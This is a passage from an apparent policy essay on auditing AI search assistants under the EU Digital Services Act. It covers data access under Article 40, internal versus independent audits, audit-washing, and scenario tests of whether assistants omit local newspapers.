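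An auditor would benefit most from a log of the pages that ChatGPT's search found but its answers did not cite. With that log, the auditor could tell whether a local newspaper was dropped during the search or afterwards. But *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that Article 40 never defines "data", and companies tend to interpret it as predefined, anonymised and aggregated figures. A table of citations per outlet would satisfy that interpretation without listing any rejected pages. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller about Article 40, describes the access it provides as helpful but imperfect.

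### Internal and independent audits

A company can test most of the causes in the table directly, while an outsider has to infer them from the system's output. The company can look up whether its crawler reached an article, what score the article got and whether a rule removed it. It can also run randomised experiments on its real users, as Twitter did with its timeline.

Even a company with access to its own system may not understand it. According to AlgorithmWatch, a Facebook employee once said the company did not know how a change to its news feed would turn out. A company also decides which findings to publish, so if it reports that no rule excluded a newspaper, readers can't tell whether it looked for one or left out less flattering results.

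An outsider can credibly report more about effects than about causes. Saved answers can prove that an assistant never cited a newspaper when asked 500 questions about the newspaper's town, and anyone can repeat the test. A controlled comparison can show that citations rose after the newspaper lifted its block. Neither can show that somebody at the assistant's company wanted the newspaper excluded.

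Article 37 of the DSA is meant to combine access with independence. Each designated company must pay an outside firm to audit its compliance with the act every year. The 2026 reports are now out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes such documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of them that people can query through an AI assistant.

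These audits differ from researchers' algorithm audits. An auditing firm could confirm that a company had assessed the risk to media pluralism without checking which outlets were missing. Before the rules took effect, Meßmer and Degeling warned that the lack of concrete guidelines could lead to "audit-washing", in which companies use audits to make their practices look legitimate.

One proposal is for auditors to turn each broad risk into a scenario specific enough to test. A scenario names the people affected, the harm, the part of the system involved and the wider consequence. For media pluralism, an auditor might examine whether an assistant leaves out local reporting when residents of small towns ask about a council election, so that they vote knowing less about the candidates. The auditor could ask the consumer app the residents' questions, then use the company's logs to find the step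 where the local articles dropped out.
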